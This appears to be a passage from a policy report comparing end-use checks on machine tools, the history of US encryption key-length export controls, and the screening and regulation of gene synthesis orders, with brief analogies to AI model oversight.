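American officers have no police powers in a foreign factory. They arrange visits through embassies and foreign governments, so China can delay or refuse a check. The arrangements also give the owner some warning. Before a visit, a factory can easily clear a suspicious part from a milling machine and load an approved program, but it would struggle to bring back a machine weighing many tonnes from another city. Advance notice therefore weakens a check on what a machine is making more than it weakens a check on where the machine is.

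The number of checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The rise followed a new policy that BIS announced in October 2022. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts further exports to it. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List, whose members need a licence for many or all US goods. The timing suggests the threat made China more willing to allow checks.

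The 2024 figure amounts to about one check for every 10,000 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, pointing out that most exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. Its response to the auditors' other findings was weaker. Of 642 checks it had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its database. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, who blamed poor supervision.

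### Machines that lock when someone moves them

DMG Mori and other Japanese toolmakers have built part of the check into their machines by fitting relocation sensors. If someone moves the machine, the controller stops it from running until the manufacturer unlocks it, which gives the manufacturer a chance to ask where it is now. A working lock of this kind might have kept Nanchang from using the machines, and it would not have required a visit or the Chinese government's consent. It would not stop an owner who left the machine in place from switching to missile parts.

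There is little public evidence of how many diversions these locks have prevented or how often owners have bypassed them. Machine tools outlast their electronics, which is one weakness of the locks. US government experts told GAO in 1996 that new electronics and software could easily upgrade an old machine, and companies were already offering such upgrades in China. An owner who replaces the controller may also remove the lock, but would probably lose the manufacturer's support.

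False alarms are another difficulty. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former senior BIS agent expects similar proposals to add location features to computer chips to produce many false positives, each of which BIS would have to investigate. He thinks paperwork, supply-chain tracing and end-use checks are more realistic. BIS has too few officers abroad to follow up many alarms in person.

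### When an end-use condition is worth having

GAO's earlier *Export Controls* report, from 1995, concluded that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that missile-related and dual-use goods were kept from sensitive users in China. Commerce and State Department officials agreed. But a ban on five-axis machines would have stopped the many sales that BIS approved between 2001 and 2007 as well as the few it denied. The buyers could often have gone to European makers instead, and the American government would then have had no conditions to enforce.

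Conditions are also easier to enforce for some goods than for others. The 1995 report, otherwise pessimistic, made an exception for satellite-related exports to China. A satellite awaiting launch is at a known site for a short time, usually with the seller's engineers beside it. A large machine tool has some of the same advantages. It is hard to move or hide, and if its owner depends on the manufacturer for repairs, an engineer will regularly be in the factory to make them. When McDonnell Douglas asked to move its machines to Shanghai, it could point to 14 American staff already working there.

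A service engineer sees a machine only on the day of the visit, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can monitor its customers' use continuously. The supplier also loses this chance to check once the owner can get parts and repairs elsewhere. Small components are even harder to track, because a buyer can resell them the day they arrive.

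## Why was control of encryption by key length given up?

Anyone with a copy of a 1990s encryption program, which fitted on a floppy disk, could make more copies, whereas a factory that wants a second milling machine has to buy one. The US government had little hope of checking what foreign owners did with such programs, so it mostly controlled them by a property of the program itself, the length of its key. It raised the maximum key length in stages and dropped the limit for most buyers in January 2000.

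### How long a key lasts

The secret key of an encryption program is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. Someone without the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text, a method called exhaustive search. If the cipher (the scrambling method) has no other weakness, the work needed to break it depends on the number of possible keys, which doubles with each extra bit. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

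The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for unclassified data from 1977, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, broke a DES message with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), it tested 88.8 billion keys a second on average and found the right one in 56 hours. That was lucky, because it had tried only 24.8 per cent of the keys, and an average search covers half of them. At the same speed, other key lengths would take:

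| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | 6 × 10^19 years |

These times assume that every cipher takes as long to test as DES and that machines get no faster. In practice machines do get faster, and a searcher can also divide the keys among many machines, so twice the money buys about twice the speed. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched 40-bit keys on an $83,000 graphics computer at about 830,000 keys a second, so finding a key could take up to 15 days. EFF's machine cost about three times as much and was roughly 100,000 times faster. The comparison is rough because the ciphers differed and EFF's chips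 did nothing but test keys.

The time needed to break DES fell just as quickly. Volunteers with networked computers first broke a DES message in 1997, after months of searching. By early 1998 the record was 39 days, according to EFF's announcement of its own code-breaking machine. In January 1999, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers working together broke a message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

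A regulator wants keys short enough for the country's intelligence agency to search but too long for thieves. As computing gets cheaper, thieves can soon afford searches that only the agency could afford before. Raising the limit protects users from thieves but also shuts out the agency. Users can also lengthen their keys easily, whereas a toolmaker has to work hard for each micrometre of accuracy. A bank, for example, could run DES three times with three different keys, possibly on the hardware it already had.

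Even 40-bit keys were an obstacle to large-scale eavesdropping. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, point out that an agency sifting the world's communications must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. EFF's machine, at six seconds a message, could have decrypted only about 14,000 messages a day.

### From munition to mass-market product

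For most of the Cold War the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. Altman and McGlone, in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, write that the department relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to decide which products needed a licence. Munitions rules were stricter than those for dual-use goods. Officials could refuse a licence on very general grounds, without having to consider whether foreign companies sold the same thing, and the exporter could not challenge the refusal in court.

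Some exceptions already depended on what the encryption was for. The Commerce Department's milder rules covered products designed only for banking, protecting passwords or proving that nobody had altered a message, whatever the length of their keys. Officials still asked about strength, because unusually strong encryption in a simple product suggested another purpose.

The main threshold dates from 1992, when the government agreed with the software industry to ease export controls on mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, found no analytical basis for the figure and described it as probably a political compromise. The program had to use one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4, and had to be built so that users could not alter it. Keys for the public-key method with which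 two computers agree on a secret key could be up to 512 bits long, since public keys have to be much longer than secret ones to give the same protection. To check a product, the State Department sent the company some data and a key, and compared the encrypted result with the correct answer. This test was more reliable than the paperwork Japan had accepted for Toshiba's milling machines.

The Clinton administration then tried to avoid the choice between strong and weak encryption by proposing key escrow. Users could have strong encryption if a third party kept a copy of the key, which the police could obtain with legal authority. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every key. AT&T's plan to sell an encrypted telephone had prompted the effort, according to the National Research Council's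 *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). Almost all the written comments on the proposed standard opposed it, but the government adopted it for voluntary use in February 1994.

Few private buyers wanted Clipper, so the administration used export permission as an inducement, making it depend on government access to keys as well as on key length. In 1995 it proposed allowing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. In late 1996 President Clinton transferred control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a later name for much the same idea. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

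The transfer could have made encryption subject to the Commerce Department's foreign-availability rules, but the president's order set them aside. It said that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that arguing about their availability in court would reveal secrets.

Companies and foreign governments did not widely adopt key recovery, and in 1998 the administration stopped requiring it. A rule published on 31 December let companies export 56-bit products, after a single review, to any user outside the embargoed and terrorist-listed countries. Banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries could receive 128-bit products. By then the EFF had shown that 56-bit keys gave little protection against a determined attacker.

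In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced the end of the general limit, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.

| Date | What companies could export without an individual licence | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Key length and cipher |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the maker promised key recovery; any length with key recovery | Key length and access to the key |
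| December 1998 | 56-bit products to most users; 128-bit products to listed kinds of customer | Key length and customer |
| January 2000 | Any length to non-government users; "retail" products to governments too | Kind of product and customer |

As with machine tools, most of the licensing burden fell on sales the government was willing to allow. The figures for fiscal 1999, the last full year before the change, come from the *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) of the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security). Those for later years come from the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* (2003).

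| Fiscal year | Processed | Approved | Denied | Returned | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1,749 | 1,517 | 20 | 212 | $3.7 billion |
| 2000 | 1,094 | 842 | 9 | 243 | $1.9 billion |
| 2002 | 529 | 391 | 11 | 127 | $28.2 million |

In 1999 the government refused about one application in 90, but this understates the control's effect. Companies had told the National Research Council that they did not apply when officials hinted at a refusal, and negotiated changes to their products before applying. The value of licensed exports then fell by more than 99 per cent in three years, mainly because most sales no longer needed a licence.

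### Did the limits buy time?

The government did not expect to stop strong encryption permanently. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign communications would decline, and the National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay that decline. Licensing also gave the NSA detailed knowledge of American products and some influence over their design.

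Supporters of the controls argued that they had delayed the spread of encryption, since few businesses abroad used it and much of the traffic American agencies intercepted was unencrypted. The Council agreed that the controls had slowed its spread. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms built encryption into ordinary software. But encryption was also rare inside the United States, where no law restricted it, so some foreign users had probably not thought about security.

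Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, but they judged that the policy had succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That seems fair if success means keeping encryption out of general use. The policy was much less successful against the most capable targets. Major powers wrote their own ciphers, and the Council said that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice.

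The delay also affected Americans. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second version for the home market was expensive to sell and support. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a free download limited to 40-bit encryption and, for North American buyers, a boxed version with 128-bit encryption. Most American users had the download because it was easier to get.

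Exceptions for trusted customers did not always help. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files at a multinational company's support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage. Companies under American control could generally get licences for strong encryption, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual exception did not easily cover it.

### What changed the government's mind?

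Critics most often pointed to foreign encryption products. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* reports that a software trade association counted 143 of them in 1993, against 133 American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports two later surveys, in which Trusted Information Systems, a security company, found 656 foreign products from 29 countries in 1997, and George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries in June 1999.

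These totals exaggerate the competition. Only about 167 products in the 1999 survey definitely used strong encryption. When the National Research Council read the brochures and manuals behind an earlier count, it found a British product that accepted a key of one character and an Israeli one whose minimum key length could be set to zero. By then, Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it had listed. American security products were not necessarily better, but a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. An office that wanted encryption inside its word processor therefore could not easily find a substitute for an American product, although a foreign army could.

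Free copying on the internet also weakened the controls, since a single leaked copy could supply everyone. Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free American program for encrypting messages, quickly spread abroad although exporting it without a licence was a crime. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The rules were also hard to apply to the internet. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that an American could post encryption software online if the directory's name changed every few minutes and a notice said that the software was only for users in the United States and Canada.

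But PGP was difficult to use, and officials whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed did not consider it a serious commercial threat. Diffie and Landau give more weight to open-source software, whose makers publish the source code, the text that programmers write. If an American open-source operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The controls assumed that each product came from an identifiable company that could be held responsible for it.

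The software industry's main argument was lost sales, but the estimates varied so much that they were nearly useless. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Specialist security products alone were worth several hundred million dollars a year, while all the computers and programs that might contain encryption were worth many tens of billions. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research organisation, predicted that existing policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, including indirect losses.

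The argument worked even though nobody had measured the losses well. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants, including former NSA officials, industry lobbyists and privacy campaigners, about why the government gave up key escrow. Most of them attributed the decision to industry's fear of losing foreign customers, who would not buy products that the US government could unlock. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that nobody examined this claim closely or would have believed market research from the NSA. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and only about a fifth of the people invited took part. They also concern key escrow, which faded from late 1997, rather than the decision to end the length limits two years later, though the same companies were campaigning against both.

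Electronic commerce made the limits much harder to defend. The older rules let banks use strong encryption because the world's financial system needed protection, and banks were then the main commercial users of encryption. Once shops and their customers were sending card numbers over the internet, the same reasoning justified exempting almost everyone. Diffie and Landau consider the internet the most conspicuous cause of the reversal. They add that the US military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if its makers could also export it.

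The White House faced a deadline from Congress in 1999. Five House committees had approved versions of a bill to relax the controls, and the White House announced its own changes before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau think the White House gave way to avoid losing control of the policy altogether. But Congress was less certain to relax the controls than that suggests, because two of the committees had rewritten the bill to be much more restrictive.

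### Source code as speech

The controls also covered publishing source code, which brought them into conflict with the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech in the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, which produces a fingerprint for checking whether data has changed, into a way of encrypting messages. The government let people export hash functions but not encryption, although the two could share nearly all their code. In February 1995, with EFF's support, Bernstein sued for the right to publish without a licence.

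In April 1996 a federal judge in California, Marilyn Patel, ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. She later struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new export rules were issued before that panel could do so.

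Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he had foreign students. Under the rules, releasing controlled software or technology to a foreigner inside the United States could count as an export (now called a deemed export), so he might have needed a licence to teach his own encryption program. The appeals court for his region also held that source code was protected speech, but it ruled in April 2000, three months after the rules had changed. Philip Karn had lost his challenge in Washington in 1996, even though anyone could already buy the code at issue abroad in a printed book. The judge called the export of a disk containing that code a political question.

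The participants disagree about how much the cases mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the rulings were the main reason the government retreated from key escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, said the rulings were never a material consideration in the policy papers sent to senior officials. McConnell was closer to the decision, but the appeals court ruled for Bernstein only four months before Gore's announcement, and a Supreme Court defeat could have ended the government's control over all published source code.

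The court cases probably better explain why source code got special treatment than why the key-length limits ended. The rules of January 2000 made it much easier to publish code online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, but no court had said that a company had a right to sell finished encryption products abroad. Whether AI model weights count as speech is a separate question.

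The National Research Council had recommended gradually relaxing the controls in 1996. Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had security clearances, and many had served in government, so officials could not easily say that it was unaware of the secret evidence. The panel concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that products using DES should be easy to export. The government took more than two years to follow the advice on DES, which was obsolete by then.

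### What the government kept

The 2000 rules kept encryption on the control list. A company still had to submit a product for technical review before selling it abroad. It could then export the product under a licence exception called ENC, which covered keys of any length, but for many products it had to report its exports. The government gave up most of its power to refuse sales but still learned what companies were selling, which had been one of the original purposes of the controls.

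The rules distinguished between products partly by how people bought and used them. A "retail" product was generally available to the public and easy to install, and customers could not easily change its encryption. Companies could sell retail products to both foreign governments and private buyers, except in sanctioned countries, but still needed a licence to sell other products to governments. Diffie and Landau note that Microsoft's Windows NT operating system became free to export with strong encryption, while custom-designed telephone switches did not. The distinction let the American government keep some influence over the equipment that protected national communications networks, the main target of its eavesdropping.

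The two products could use the same cipher with the same key length. The rule now depended on the product's function and its buyer, so it was less a component control and more an end-user control.

The change brought back the difficulty of identifying buyers. BMC Engineering, commenting on the rules in 2000, said the control could not be enforced on internet sales because the seller could not verify information about the end user. The retail category reduced this problem by making the identity of most customers irrelevant. In the first months of the new rules, 65 per cent of the strong encryption items that officials reviewed qualified as retail. The remaining products, such as large network switches, had fewer and more visible buyers.

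In October 2000 the United States stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers of encryption in the European Union and eight other countries, after the EU had freed its own trade with close partners. Only code-breaking products still needed a licence for export to those countries. These products search for keys or exploit weaknesses in ciphers to defeat the protection of a user's data, and the market for them is small.

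Other countries also dropped their limits. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement freed keys of up to 56 bits from control but set a 64-bit limit for mass-market products, which had previously had none. The Clinton administration hoped that the new limit would make its allies restrict stronger products. The members removed that limit two years later. In June 2002 the United States adopted its own mass-market rule, which let companies export widely sold products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations after a 30-day review, without a licence or later reports.

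In June 2010, a further change exempted many products whose primary function is not security, computing, communications or networking. A video game or household appliance can use strong encryption to support its main function without coming under the encryption controls. Before the change, adding a standard cipher to almost any product could bring it under the controls, and by 2010 manufacturers were adding ciphers to nearly everything.

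The list still has a key-length threshold, generally 56 bits for ordinary secret-key ciphers, but almost every modern product exceeds it, so it no longer separates sensitive products from harmless ones. Companies can now classify many products themselves and send the government an annual report instead of waiting for a review. Since March 2021 they have not had to notify the government when they publish source code that uses standard encryption. They still need licences to sell some network equipment, specialised products and code-breaking tools to many foreign governments, and to sell to sanctioned destinations.

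### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The old limits lasted longer in software than in law. In the 1990s American companies built "export-grade" modes into web browsers and servers so that programs with strong encryption in the United States could communicate with programs with weak encryption abroad. Many servers still accepted these modes in 2015, usually because nobody had turned them off.

That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. An attacker who intercepted the connection could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit public key, the maximum the State Department had allowed in 1992, and a flaw in several major browsers made them accept it. The attacker could break a key of that length with rented computers and then read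 or alter what the user sent.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and exploited export-grade limits in another common method of agreeing on keys. People using software newer than the 1990s, and people inside the United States, could also be victims. Browser makers and website operators had to remove the weak modes one program and one server at a time, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

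## What does screening gene synthesis orders control?

A laboratory that needs a gene can paste its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. The sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for one of the four bases, the chemical units that form the DNA chain. The company builds a molecule to match it. Some orders are for short chains, called oligonucleotides, and others are for whole genes of hundreds or thousands of bases. Mehta and Hopkins report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms.

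Gene synthesis poses a danger because a skilled person can build some viruses from DNA. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the rules on DNA orders back to that experiment.

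A gene synthesis company has to read an order to fill it, so it can check the contents before making anything. A toolmaker, by contrast, doesn't see what its machine cuts after delivery, and a software company doesn't see the messages its customers encrypt.

Almost every order is harmless. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a trial of the screening program SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and oligonucleotides made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. The program found no match on its lists for 96 per cent of them, passed more than 99 per cent in all, and flagged 0.85 per cent. About half of the flagged sequences matched unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several companies had asked to be told about. Others matched harmless genes from regulated microbes.

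### How a company screens an order

*Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with synthesis companies and others in the field, found that the companies follow broadly similar steps. They check who the customer is and whether the customer belongs to an organisation with a legitimate use for synthetic DNA. They also use software to compare the order with "sequences of concern", which come mainly from organisms and toxins that governments regulate.

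The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the usual method in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). For each stretch of the order, screening software finds the most similar known sequence, or "best match". It flags the stretch if the best match comes from a regulated organism and does not also occur in an unregulated one. Related organisms share many genes, so flagging everything that resembles a pathogen's DNA would stop a great deal of ordinary research. The software also makes the same comparison for the protein the DNA would code for.

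A company can still fill a flagged order, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need pieces of dangerous viruses. A specialist looks at the match and, if it is real, the company asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate purpose. HHS suggests asking for the intended use, the name of a biosafety officer, a publication record, grant numbers or proof of registration with the federal programme for dangerous pathogens. If doubts remain, the company should refuse the order and contact the FBI. HHS also advises companies to keep records of flagged orders for at least three years. Members of the main trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), keep their screening results for eight years.

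The check on legitimacy, like a pre-licence visit to a factory, shows who the customer is but not what the customer will do later. Identity checks on users of AI models have the same limit.

Screening therefore combines a component control with an end-user control. The company first checks the DNA sequence, regardless of what the customer intends to do with it. It has to do this for each order, whereas a toolmaker can classify a model of milling machine once. If the sequence is flagged, the company checks the customer more closely. A legitimate laboratory can still buy a flagged sequence, so screening isn't a ban. It doesn't control use either, because the company may ask about the customer's plans but doesn't check later whether the customer kept to them.

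The sequence a customer orders is also a better indicator of danger than the number of axes on a machine tool, because a toxin gene has far fewer uses than a five-axis mill.

Congress had already tried controlling the item alone. A 2004 law made it a crime to make or acquire smallpox virus without authorisation, with a sentence of 25 years to life, and defined the virus to include any derivative with more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covered the harmless relative that doctors use as a smallpox vaccine. Synthesis companies worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the provision.

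### Errors and costs

An expert has to spend time resolving each false alarm. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts the share of orders flagged at about 5 per cent and the time to review each flag at several hours. At that rate, 10,000 orders would produce 500 flags, compared with 85 at the rate in the SecureDNA trial. If each flag took three hours, the reviews would take 1,500 hours in the first case and 255 in the second. The comparison is rough because one figure counts orders and the other counts sequences, but the choice of software and list clearly affects the workload a great deal.

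*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. This is probably an average over all orders, because several hours of an expert's time would cost far more. Even a small sum matters to a company with thin margins. *Safety by design* points out that the price of DNA has fallen while the cost of screening has not. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of what the customer pays.

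In 2009, to save money, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed screening orders without a human expert. Software would compare each order with a preselected but continually updated list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster but less thorough than what many companies were already doing. Critics objected, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September.

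In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis which estimated that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect a similar result in the United States. Any such estimate depends on how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces that likelihood. Nobody can measure either directly, so the costs are much better known than the benefits.

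Screening's miss rate is also harder to measure than its false alarm rate. In 2023 there were no widely available standard benchmarks for screening software. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that recent tests found gaps in screening at several companies in the United States.

### American guidance from 2010 to 2024

In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended compulsory common standards for screening, and a requirement that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. A working group of officials chose voluntary guidance instead. Guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed, and it would not require a new regulator.

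The guidance HHS issued in October 2010 was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It asked companies to screen all double-stranded DNA orders and to be able to detect a sequence of concern as short as 200 bases inside a longer order. Some commenters thought the 200-base window was too short, and others thought it had no scientific basis. HHS agreed that the number was arbitrary but kept it. The government had similarly settled on 40-bit keys for exported software without any analysis to support that length.

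A shorter screening window catches smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence but produces more false alarms, because short stretches are more likely to resemble harmless sequences. When HHS asked for comments in 2020, most respondents who addressed window length favoured 40 to 50 bases. The revised guidance of October 2023 kept the minimum at 200 bases but recommended moving to 50 within three years. It extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also advised laboratories, resellers and makers of synthesis machines, as well as the companies that fill orders.

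The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then tied the recommendations to federal funding. Under its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), anyone with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the framework. The companies only had to declare that they followed it. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, OSTP planned screening at 200 bases from 26 April 2025 and at 50 bases from 13 October 2026.

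OSTP also narrowed its definition of a dangerous sequence. The guidance of 2010 and 2023 covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism, including genes that do nothing harmful. After complaints about the first draft of the framework, OSTP limited it in September 2024 to regulated organisms' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower rule matches the danger more closely but is harder to apply, because somebody has to know what each gene does. In 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

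President Biden had ordered the framework in his executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

### The replacement of November 2026

The replacement, called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared 15 months late on 5 November 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The government will phase it in, with full effect in October 2027.

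| US measure | Who has to comply | What companies should screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody | Double-stranded DNA, with a 200-base window |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody | DNA and RNA of 200 bases or more, falling to 50 within three years |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal life-science funding | 200 bases from April 2025 and 50 from October 2026, as planned |
| 2026 policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding | Orders of 50 bases or more, using a screener that the government has verified |

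The largest change is that a company's own declaration that it screens orders is no longer enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will set standards, test the screening services and keep the list of sequences of concern. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. To be listed, a company must send its orders to a verified screener, check its customers' identities, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

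A laboratory that buys from anyone else can immediately lose its government funding and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. The US government can penalize these laboratories much more heavily than it could the Chinese company that moved McDonnell Douglas's machine tools, because the laboratories depend on its money.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later administration can revise it.

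### Who screens, and what the others save

The government relied on funding conditions partly because it can set terms for its own grants without a new law. Trump's May 2025 order also called for legislative proposals, due within 180 days, to cover research without federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate synthesis.

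Federal money reaches a large part of the market. By one estimate, about three quarters of human pathogen research in the United States has federal funding. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell to federally funded laboratories have to screen too. A purchasing rule therefore gives foreign suppliers, which would weaken an export control, a reason to comply.

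The rule works indirectly, however. It binds federally funded scientists, nearly all of them harmless, and relies on their suppliers choosing to screen everybody. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but the rule doesn't require it. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen anyone.

Accounts differ on how many companies screen. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found in 2015 that most American companies followed the voluntary guidance. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened but smaller ones were inconsistent. Both accounts could be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply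 chain* (2026). That goal suggests the present share is lower.

A company that does not screen saves the cost of software and expert reviewers, can ship sooner, and asks its customers fewer questions. These advantages explain why large synthesis companies have asked for a legal requirement, whereas American software companies fought the limits on encryption. The large synthesis companies already pay for screening, and a law would make rivals that don't screen pay for it too.

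They may also gain if small competitors cannot afford to comply, a risk Mehta and Hopkins warn of. Free screening tools such as SecureDNA reduce that risk, but a small company would still need someone to judge the flagged orders.

### Proposals to make screening compulsory

On 3 June 2026, life scientists, security experts, former White House officials and the heads of major AI companies published an open letter calling on Congress to make screening mandatory. The policy groups Institute for Progress and Foundation for American Innovation organised the letter. The full text is in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

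The signatories argue that AI may reduce the expertise someone needs to make a biological weapon, although they call the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". They also want companies to record every order. Investigators could then trace a threat that got past the first check, and knowing this might deter people from trying. The records would still have some value if the list of dangerous sequences were incomplete.

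The main Senate bill, S. 3741, comes from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would direct the Commerce Department to require synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Companies would also undergo audits, and civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026).

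H.R. 10197, a House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), would amend a federal research law to support screening.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
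|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, United States | Requires companies to screen orders and customers | Introduced January 2026; not passed by mid-November |
| H.R. 10197, United States | Would strengthen the security of DNA synthesis in domestic and foreign trade | In committee; not passed by mid-November |
| H.R. 3029, United States | Amends a research law to support screening | On the House schedule for the week of 20 July 2026 |
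| EU Biotech Act | Requires screening by all companies selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Advises companies and users to screen and keep records | Published October 2024; voluntary |

The European proposal is the strongest of these. National authorities would audit companies according to risk, and a company that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. The proposal would apply to private customers as well as publicly funded ones, so a company could not avoid screening by choosing whom to sell to.

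The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 but has some requirements of its own, such as that companies should ask regular customers to update their information every 18 months. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition to enforce its guidance.

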